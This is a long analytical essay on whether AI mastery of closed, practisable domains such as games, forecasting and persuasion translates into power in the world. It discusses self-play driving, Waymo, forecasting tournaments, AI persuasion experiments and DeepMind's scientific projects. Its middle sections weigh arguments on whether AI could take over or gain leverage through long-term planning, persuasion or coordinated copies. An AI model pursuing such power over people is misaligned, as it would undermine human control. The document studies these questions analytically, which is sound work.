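Lee expected self-play to have limited value for driving, because simulated people don't behave like real ones. Researchers at Apple have since produced evidence against this view. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained entirely through self-play, with no recordings of human driving. The network drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, about a billion miles, in under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs. The researchers estimate that this cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the whole run.

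Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a simple map, and one network controls all of them, from lorries to pedestrians. The simulator rewards each road user for reaching its destination and penalises collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. It applies domain randomisation to people's behaviour by varying the size of each reward at random from one road user to the next, so some drive cautiously, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The network's input doesn't show which sort of driver is approaching, so the network has to learn to cope with all of them.

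Most driving is uneventful, and the network learns almost nothing from it. The researchers therefore discarded up to 80% of the experience and kept the moments when an action turned out noticeably better or worse than the network had predicted.

They then tested the network, without further training, on three standard simulated driving benchmarks, and it beat the best specialised program on each. In 44,097 short scenes based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions, but the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and its own fault. In more than half of the collisions, the benchmark's simulated drivers made a crash unavoidable, for example by swerving straight into the car. In its own simulator, the network drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

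Gigaflow shows that self-play can teach merging, unprotected turns and driving in heavy traffic, and that these skills carry over to road layouts recorded in real cities. It doesn't show that the network could drive a real car. The network received the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some noise, and never had to interpret a camera image. *Pictura* notes that hardly any real sensors could supply such information. The network trained on eight synthetic maps, and most test scenes from real cities lasted 8 to 14 seconds. The figure of 3 million kilometres comes from traffic made up of copies of the network, so it can't be compared with a human crash rate. These copies may also share habits that human drivers don't expect, as happened in co-operative games.

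Later work has had mixed results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach, with the eventual aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, but its models did not match Gigaflow's performance. In *DriveZero* (2026), training with up to ten copies of the network in traffic worked about as well as training one car among scripted vehicles. Huge amounts of simulated practice may therefore matter more than playing against copies, although this test was much smaller than Gigaflow's, which used 150 copies.

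Other researchers are working on the limits. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to networks that receive simplified images. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses the risk that self-play drivers cannot coordinate safely with people, using a model of human driving to keep their behaviour closer to what people expect. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data, much as the Diplomacy programs did.

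The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress, because systems often have to learn about unusual cases by doing real tasks, where mistakes can have serious consequences. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), he accepts that convincing simulations would count strongly against this view. Gigaflow is a step towards such a simulation. A much better test of his view would be whether a car that learned in such a simulator could drive safely in a new city after very little real driving.

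### Are driverless cars superhuman?

Waymo's cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary streets in five American metropolitan areas. Two separate comparisons support this, and none of the objections comes close to cancelling the difference. The result doesn't cover freeways or snow, and it applies to a service in which the software can request help from remote staff when it can't interpret a situation.

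"Superhuman" means better than the best people, however, and these comparisons use the average of everyone on the road, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but says nobody has good data on how far such people drive. Identifying the best individual drivers is even harder, because a clean record doesn't show that a driver is exceptional. At Waymo's estimate of the human rate, an average driver would be in about three injury crashes over a lifetime of 850,000 miles on these streets, but about 4% of average drivers would have none by luck alone. Waymo's cars are clearly safer than the human average on these streets, but nobody knows whether they are safer than the best human drivers.

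Reaching this point took far more real driving than any person does. Waymo had driven 20 million miles by 2021, or about 24 lifetimes of driving, and its driverless cars have since covered about 320 lifetimes. Some of this driving helped engineers find problems and improve the simulator, and some of it served as proof of safety. Better simulators could greatly reduce the driving needed for development, but not the driving needed for proof, because showing a low death rate on real roads takes the same number of miles however the car learned to drive.

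## Do the features that make a domain learnable also limit its power in the world?

Driving was hard to learn in simulation because it involves unforeseen situations, other people's decisions and accidents too rare to measure quickly. A chess program faces none of these problems, but some writers argue that the same isolation keeps it from having much effect on anything else. Their argument has five steps:

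1. AI most easily becomes superhuman where it can practise cheaply and a program can score every attempt.
2. This is possible only where results don't depend on unknown facts, on choices that people make outside the rules, or on feedback that takes years to arrive.
3. Open-world leverage depends on exactly these things. People gain money, security and control by finding out what others don't know, by getting others to act, and by making decisions that pay off much later.
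4. So practice in a learnable domain doesn't teach the skills that bring leverage.
5. Mastery of such a domain therefore gives little leverage.

The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest. A pocket calculator has no skill with people, but engineers use its answers to build bridges. The second premise is also too strong, since AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory data, rather than from practice, to predict protein shapes that nobody had measured.

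### Chaos and long-range plans

The best defence of the third premise is about planning. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman divide goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. Engineers can test a bridge design before building it, but nobody can confidently judge a ten-year company strategy until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to overtake people at many short-term tasks, including software engineering and hacking. They doubt that an AI with long-term plans of its own would have a decisive advantage over people who use AI built for short-term tasks as a tool. They illustrate this with two imagined firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

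Their main reason is chaos, in the loose sense that small differences now lead to large differences later. In their illustrative graph of predictability over time, events further ahead are less certain and take more skill to predict as well as possible. Beyond some point, however, a simple rule of thumb does as well as the most sophisticated forecaster. In weather forecasting, for example, heavy computation helps most for forecasts of days to weeks, and much less beyond that.

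Extra ability brings diminishing returns. Suppose, for example, that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the initial error then extends the useful forecast by only two days. Making that error a thousand times smaller adds about 20 days, and a million times smaller about 40.

In chess, a program can sacrifice its queen because it has calculated an answer to each likely reply. A business plan with that many branches would depend on replies that nobody can list. Barak and Edelman also argue that long plans are hard to learn by reinforcement. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a trial gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000.

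But chaos limits planning more than adapting. A sailor can't predict next week's waves but can still reach port by correcting course. Similarly, a system that made slightly better decisions than its competitors every day could accumulate a lot of money without forecasting the next decade. Barak and Edelman would class much of this as short-term skill, which people could use too. Their argument is better evidence against an AI that wins through one brilliant long plan than against leverage in general.

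They also cite Dal Bó and colleagues, who compared Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests across occupations. Earnings are in thousands of kronor a year.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
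| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would score in the top 0.1% on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the mean. But even the heads of large firms score lower on average than doctors.

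The table is weak evidence for their view. Among chief executives, the average score rises with firm size, although larger firms presumably need longer plans that involve more people. Doctors may score highly partly because medical schools select for good exam results. Every group in the table lies within about one standard deviation of the others, so the data can't show what a mind far outside the human range would gain.

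### Are most tasks unlike chess?

Arvind Narayanan, whose views on driving came up earlier, and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make a broader claim in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they doubt that it will greatly surpass people at most of the tasks that matter. A slide in Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the same work, lists three kinds of limit on human ability:

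- Computational limits, as in chess, where people can't examine enough positions.
- Intrinsic limits, as in writing.
- Knowledge limits, as in medical research.

The slide gives only these examples. A plausible reading is that readers would hardly notice an improvement on the best human writing, and that even a brilliant medical researcher has to wait for trial results. On that reading, more computing power would help a great deal only with the first kind of task. Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess, which in the terms used here means that most have little headroom.

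The essay turns this into a prediction, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes in full. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", which skill cannot remove, and that people are already close to this limit. One such task is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at it, particularly if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about a second task, persuading others to act against their own interests.

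Critics reply that people can easily mistake their own limits for limits of the task. *ai is not normal technology* gives the example of protein structure prediction, which had stalled for years before AlphaFold. A stall in human progress looks the same whether or not better results are possible. But biologists had good reason to think better predictions were possible, because they knew from Anfinsen's work that a protein's sequence can be enough to determine its structure. Nobody has comparable evidence that today's facts determine the result of an election four years from now.

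### Closed tasks with open consequences

A closed domain can still have strong effects on the outside world, because those effects depend on what people or machines do with the results.

| | Results matter little outside the task | Results can bring money, security, resources or control |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Chess, Go, Stratego | Protein structure prediction, betting on an election, finding a flaw in a given program |
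| Open | Telling a bedtime story, decorating a room | Running a company, negotiating a treaty |

The argument from learnability works best if nearly everything falls in the top left or bottom right box. Cases in the top right box, such as betting on an election, are a problem for it. Election betting is a closed task because a bettor can only buy or sell at stated prices and the official result settles the bet. But the result depends on millions of people's choices, and a good bettor makes real money.

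The power a program gives its users can also change without any change to the program. If two countries agreed to settle a border dispute with a game of Go, the country with the better Go program would have a great deal of leverage.

### What people can measure

The pattern may also reflect which abilities people can detect. Suppose AI were superhuman at 100 tasks, and half of them gave it leverage. If researchers could reliably score 90% of the tasks without leverage but only 10% of those with it, they would identify 45 superhuman skills without leverage and five with it. Ninety percent of the known superhuman skills would lack leverage, compared with 50% of all of them.

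Games make this bias likely. People design them to produce a clear winner and usually to ensure that losing does little harm. Chess may therefore be both measurable and harmless because it is a game, so it is weak evidence about whether learnable tasks in general lack power.

Measurement can also mislead in the other direction, by making AI look more useful than it is. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's own tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

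Persuasion and forecasting make better tests than board games, because both have scores and both concern the world outside the task.

### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired members of the British public with either a person or an AI model for a typed conversation about a policy. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

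| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and looked up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

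The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in its conversations also fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

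So people were not near the limit of persuasion in typed conversation, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor supposed. By their classification, the debaters had a computational limit, much like a chess player's. But the experiment provides no evidence that the AI finds better arguments than a champion debater when both can write only as much as a person can. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also allowed people simple tools, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and accept that this may have slowed the human persuaders. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs might have closed some of the gap.

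Most of the conversations also didn't ask anyone to act against their own interests. In the closest test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. Giving a few pence to charity is very different from handing over one's savings, so this part of the prediction remains largely untested.

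The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting gives a cleaner test, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on 99 questions. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points, a margin that could easily be due to chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

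By July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. In September, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth. Earlier that summer, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an AI winning at 15%.

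Most of these systems combine general language models with programs that search for news and data and compare several forecasts. They didn't learn forecasting in an isolated world, but their builders can give them a snapshot of past information and rerun an old question. A person who already knows the answer can't forecast it afresh. Forecasting is therefore partly resettable, even though nobody can simulate world politics.

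Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes the claims that AI now matches them. Its *Not So Fast* points out that one language model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so some systems may mostly be copying human bettors. It also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, also from Good Judgment, adds that Metaculus's professionals are not the same group as the company's superforecasters, whom AI has never faced in a proper contest. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about copying is serious, because a system that repeats the market price can look as good as the best people while adding nothing to what they know.

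Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, also describes the tournament results cautiously, as more like exhibition matches than strict tests. The author thinks AI generally has worse judgement than people but makes up for it by doing a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. As in the persuasion experiment, the machine's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can process.

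Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* trained people, and parity is consistent with that. In the test that best fits their wording, a team of professionals finished slightly ahead of AI. But AI closed most of a large gap in about a year, and the prediction will now hold only if progress stops near the human level.

### How much better could a forecaster be?

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability q and someone forecasts p, the expected score is

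(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Skill can reduce only the first term. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22, and a perfect forecaster would still have an expected score of 0.21. This second term is the irreducible error that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. It isn't completely fixed, because q depends on what a forecaster could know. Someone who has seen a private poll may face much less uncertainty than someone who hasn't.

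In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten tries to estimate how much better forecasting can get. He starts with Daniel Reeves's argument that there is little room for improvement. Reeves bases this on a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings. Alexander replies that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues deliberately keep contests even, for example through salary caps. Guessing 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. Markets improved on this by 0.04 in the sports data, while Metaculus's professionals improve on it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions.

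Alexander then makes three rough guesses about how good the best possible forecaster could be, based on earlier advances in forecasting and on how far chess programs have surpassed people. Suppose a market of very good forecasters gives an event a 50% chance, and the event happens. His guesses imply that the best possible forecaster would on average have said 54%, 56% or 62%. He admits the calculations are crude, and puts the chance that AI will far surpass top human forecasters at about 70%.

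An improvement of four points would be modest, but it could still bring considerable leverage. A bettor who pays 50 cents for a contract with a 54% chance of paying a dollar makes an average profit of 8% per bet. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Luck could explain much of that return, and he told Alexander that he couldn't multiply his money by the same factor again. The easy money on Kalshi was limited, and rivals with similar systems had started to compete for it.

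### Power that depends on other people

Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on limits outside the AI system, such as the size of a market. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI's power are of this kind, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. This argument would hold even if AI became much better than people at forecasting. Hackenburg and colleagues mention similar limits on persuasion. An AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, and outside a paid experiment few will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.

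In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes that physicists don't run the world, and that presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, though Britain gained enormously from having many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, without any single AI outwitting everyone. A reader commented that thousands of near-identical copies of an AI could act as a group, which a lone genius can't do.

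External limits can also loosen when people find a system useful. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that customers of Mantic, another forecasting company, already use its system when making trading decisions, and that the company has worked for the British government. The customers hold most of the leverage in these cases, and an AI adviser would gain influence of its own only if they came to follow its advice without checking it.

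Customers deciding what to do usually need conditional forecasts, which are harder. They want to know what will happen *if* they raise prices or change a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats the best people on standard questions, but that it did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind top superforecasters on such questions. The argument from learnability is strongest here, because a company that raises its prices never finds out what would have happened if it hadn't.

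## Did DeepMind's work on games lead to results in science and control?

DeepMind's founders hoped that mastering games would eventually lead to results outside games. The company's stated mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to advance science and benefit humanity. In *Using AI to accelerate scientific discovery*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hassabis (2022) explains that the company started with games because researchers can test an algorithm quickly, make mistakes without harming anyone, and measure the program's improvement by its win rate.

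DeepMind usually aimed for high performance on one game first, then removed the parts of the program specific to that game. AlphaZero had nothing designed only for Go, yet it was stronger than every version of AlphaGo. If this pattern continued, similar programs might eventually work on problems in science.

A later project could take its algorithm from the work on games, or only the habit of choosing problems that resemble games, or the people and money that the victories attracted. DeepMind's accounts tend not to distinguish these. For example, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes the "journey of AlphaZero" from games to unsolved mathematics.

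### Matrix multiplication as a single-player game

AlphaTensor fits that description well because it inherited AlphaZero's algorithm. It looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, for example in graphics and neural networks. The method taught in school takes eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again each time two blocks are multiplied, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

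Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a game. The board is a three-dimensional table, S, of the products that still have to go into each entry of the answer. For 2×2 matrices it starts with eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the school method. The player chooses three lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w, and the board changes to

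S − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

Here u selects entries of the first matrix to add together, and v does the same for the second. The move multiplies the two sums, and w determines which entries of the answer receive the result. (The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the others.) When the board is all zeros, the moves form a correct method, with one multiplication per move. The player loses a point for each move, and loses more for running out of moves before clearing the board.

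Good moves can look bad at first. If the entries of each 2×2 matrix are numbered from 1 to 4, row by row, one of Strassen's seven multiplications is (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), which goes into entries 1 and 4 of the answer. It expands to four products, which all go into both entries, but only a₁b₁ belongs in entry 1 and only a₄b₄ in entry 4. As an opening move, it therefore clears two of the eight 1s but creates six −1s. This leaves 12 non-zero entries on the board, so a player who always tried to clear as much of the board as possible would never choose it.

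Like AlphaZero, AlphaTensor uses a network to guide a tree search, and the network estimates how many moves remain. Most of the interesting cases have more than a trillion possible moves, so the search considers only a sample of them. The researchers also trained AlphaTensor on solved boards. Breaking a board down into moves is hard, but building one from random moves is easy, so they could generate as many solved boards as they liked. Training on both these boards and AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than training on either alone.

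AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Fawzi and colleagues believe this was the first improvement in that setting on Strassen's method, which needs 49. The reduction grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes five rounds of the method, which use 47⁵ (about 229 million) multiplications instead of 49⁵ (about 282 million).

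The method with 47 multiplications doesn't work with ordinary numbers, for which AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49. AlphaTensor did beat the record for other matrix sizes in ordinary arithmetic, such as multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one, which went from 80 multiplications to 76.

In another version of the game, the reward depended on how fast the method ran on a particular chip. The resulting methods multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than commonly used ones on an Nvidia V100 and a second-generation Google TPU. But Communications of the ACM called AlphaTensor's results more theoretical than practical at that point.

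### The same record without learning

Mathematicians soon improved on some of these results. *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story* (2022), which appeared in the same month as AlphaTensor, presented a better method for multiplying 5×5 matrices modulo 2.

| Matrices | School method | Best before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Best known in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
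| 4×4, modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 5×5, modulo 2 | 125 | 98 | 96 | 93 |
| 4×4, ordinary numbers | 64 | 49 | 49 | 48 |

The records modulo 2 now come mostly from a simpler technique, called flip-graph search. It starts with a correct method, such as the school one, and makes random changes that keep it correct. If two of the multiplications share a factor a, the search can rewrite them as follows:

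a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ = a⊗b⊗(c + c′) + a⊗(b′ − b)⊗c′

Both sides have the same total. Sometimes one of the new terms is zero, which saves a multiplication. The technique uses no neural network or training.

In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026), Medley, Gokul and colleagues ran an improved search on a single GPU. Starting from the school method, it found a 47-step method in all ten runs, in about 40 seconds on average. AlphaTensor had trained for a week on 64 TPUs, according to *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023).

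The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaTensor, which handled many matrix sizes at once on older chips, whereas Medley and colleagues tuned their search separately for each size and already knew that a 47-step method was possible. But their result shows that such a method can be found without a game or a learned player.

AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system built on language models, broke the record for ordinary numbers in 2025 with a 48-step method that uses complex numbers. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) cites a later paper by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic that gives a 48-step method without them.

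### Sorting short lists

DeepMind used AlphaZero's method again in AlphaDev, which Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues described in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Each move adds one instruction to a program in assembly language, the low-level code that a processor runs. The reward depends on whether the program sorts its test lists correctly and how fast it is. Correctness is easy to check for short lists, since three different numbers can be arranged in only six orders.

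DeepMind's AlphaDev found a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human-written version it was compared with. Engineers added AlphaDev's routines to LLVM's standard C++ library, which many programs use. DeepMind reported that the new library code was up to 70% faster for lists of five items but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. The gain is smaller for long lists because a program sorting one uses these routines only for the short pieces.

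Soon after the paper came out, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos showed GPT-4 the original code for sorting three numbers, and with some prompting it removed the same instruction that AlphaDev had. He had directed it to a small piece of code that he knew could be shortened, so its task was much easier than AlphaDev's. But the result suggests that finding this improvement didn't require AlphaZero's search.

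### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a network to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network adjusts the coils' voltages 10,000 times a second. Conventional systems can do this too, but engineers have to design and tune several controllers for each new plasma shape. With reinforcement learning, they can specify the shape they want in the reward.

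TCV can hold a plasma for only about three seconds and then needs about 15 minutes to cool down, so the researchers trained the network in a simulator. They varied uncertain properties of the plasma during training, much as Akkaya and colleagues varied gravity and friction for the robot hand. They also penalised the network for entering conditions the simulator modelled badly. The network then worked on the real machine without further training. It produced several plasma shapes and briefly held two separate plasmas at once.

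The tokamak result is good evidence that RL can work in an approximate simulator when engineers know where the simulator is unreliable, but the method drew little on AlphaZero. The network did no tree search and had no opponent. It learned with an algorithm that DeepMind had developed mainly for continuous control, such as moving simulated robots. A large network judged actions during training, but only a small one had to run on the tokamak, which helped with speed.

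Controlling the plasma's shape is only one of the problems in fusion power. TCV is an experiment and doesn't generate electricity. In 2025 DeepMind began working with the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems on controlling SPARC, a larger tokamak that the company was building.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Work on data-centre cooling began before AlphaGo's victory. In 2014 Jim Gao, a Google engineer, trained a neural network on sensor records to predict how efficiently a data centre would use energy. DeepMind then worked with Google on choosing settings for the cooling equipment, and in July 2016 it announced that this had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Cooling is only part of a data centre's energy use, so the overall saving was much smaller.

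At first the system made recommendations to human operators. By 2018 it controlled the equipment directly, within limits that the operators set. Every five minutes it predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose those that would use the least energy within the safety limits. DeepMind reported average savings of about 30%. In later tests at two commercial sites outside Google, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues found savings of about 9% and 13% (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

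Hassabis's Nobel lecture describes a recipe in which a learned model guides a search. The cooling system fits this recipe, but so does model predictive control, which engineers were using in oil refineries and chemical plants in the 1970s. The recipe is so broad that fitting it doesn't show that a system was developed from AlphaGo.

### The dispute over chip placement

The chip-placement work came from Google Brain, then a separate research group, which merged with DeepMind in 2023. Chip designers must decide where to put large components, such as blocks of memory. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a network to place these components one at a time. The reward was based on quick estimates of how much wire the layout would need and how crowded the wires would be. The researchers reported that in under six hours the network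 produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, and that Google had used it in designing its TPUs.

Other researchers could not confirm that Google's reinforcement learning method for chip layout beat existing methods. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested Google's published code along with their own reconstruction of missing parts. The method usually did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, an old technique that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, also criticised the original comparisons and said outsiders could not check them because Google's chip designs were secret.

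Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had not run the method properly. They said Cheng's team had skipped pre-training on other chips, which was central to the original paper, used about a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested the method on older types of chip. The critics answered that Google had not released the data it used for pre-training. Both sides had something to gain, since Google was promoting its own method and Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. *Nature* reviewed the original paper and in 2024 let it stand with an addendum.

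Google's repeated use of the method is good evidence that it produces usable chip layouts. It doesn't show that these layouts are better than those from a well-tuned conventional program, and nobody has published a comparison on Google's own chips that outsiders can repeat.

### From AlphaFold to medicines

DeepMind's work on games contributed to AlphaFold mainly as inspiration. Hassabis first heard about protein folding from a student friend in the 1990s. Around 2008 he found Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins by hand. Some players without training in biology found real structures, apparently by intuition, and made moves that looked worse at first but led to better shapes. After AlphaGo imitated the intuition of Go masters, Hassabis thought something similar might work for proteins.

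However, AlphaFold 2 did not imitate Foldit players or learn from practice as AlphaGo had. DeepMind preferred general methods, but Hassabis says the team built a great deal of knowledge about proteins into AlphaFold 2 because the predictions were valuable in themselves. The system had 32 component algorithms and was the most complicated DeepMind had built.

Biologists soon used the predictions, for example to help work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, the huge gateway through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. New drugs take longer, because knowing a protein's shape is only an early step in developing one.

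Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI, and it remains part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Isomorphic Labs says its drug-design system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts the success rates on the hardest cases at roughly a half for Isomorphic's system and a quarter for AlphaFold 3. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody outside the company has replicated its results.

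The company's drugs have taken longer to reach patients than it expected. Hassabis had said AI-designed drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of 2025. CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reports that in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026. Later that year, according to The Pharma Letter, several candidates were in the safety studies that regulators require before human trials, but no person had received one.

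On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and positive preclinical results. It said it was still moving its first drugs towards trials, but not which drug would be tested first or when. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reports a new cancer-research partnership six days later. By late November the company had not announced a dose in a human volunteer, so there was no clinical evidence that its drugs were safe or effective.

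Predicting how a molecule attaches to a protein is a fairly closed task, unlike finding out whether it helps patients. A drug can bind perfectly and still cause harm elsewhere in the body, or its target protein may turn out not to matter much in the disease. Better predictions could reduce the number of molecules chemists need to make, but they can't replace clinical trials.

### Were the games necessary?

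The three possible links to games give different answers.

| Project | AlphaZero's algorithm? | Source of practice or data | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Yes, with large additions | Exact simulator | DeepMind, including several AlphaZero researchers |
| AlphaDev | Yes, with additions | Running and timing real code | DeepMind, including several AlphaZero researchers |
| Tokamak control | No, a different form of RL | Approximate simulator | DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center |
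| Data-centre cooling | No | Sensor records | Google engineers and DeepMind |
| Chip placement | No, a different form of RL | Quick estimates of layout quality | Google Brain |
| AlphaFold | No | Measured structures and related sequences | DeepMind, including specialists in proteins |

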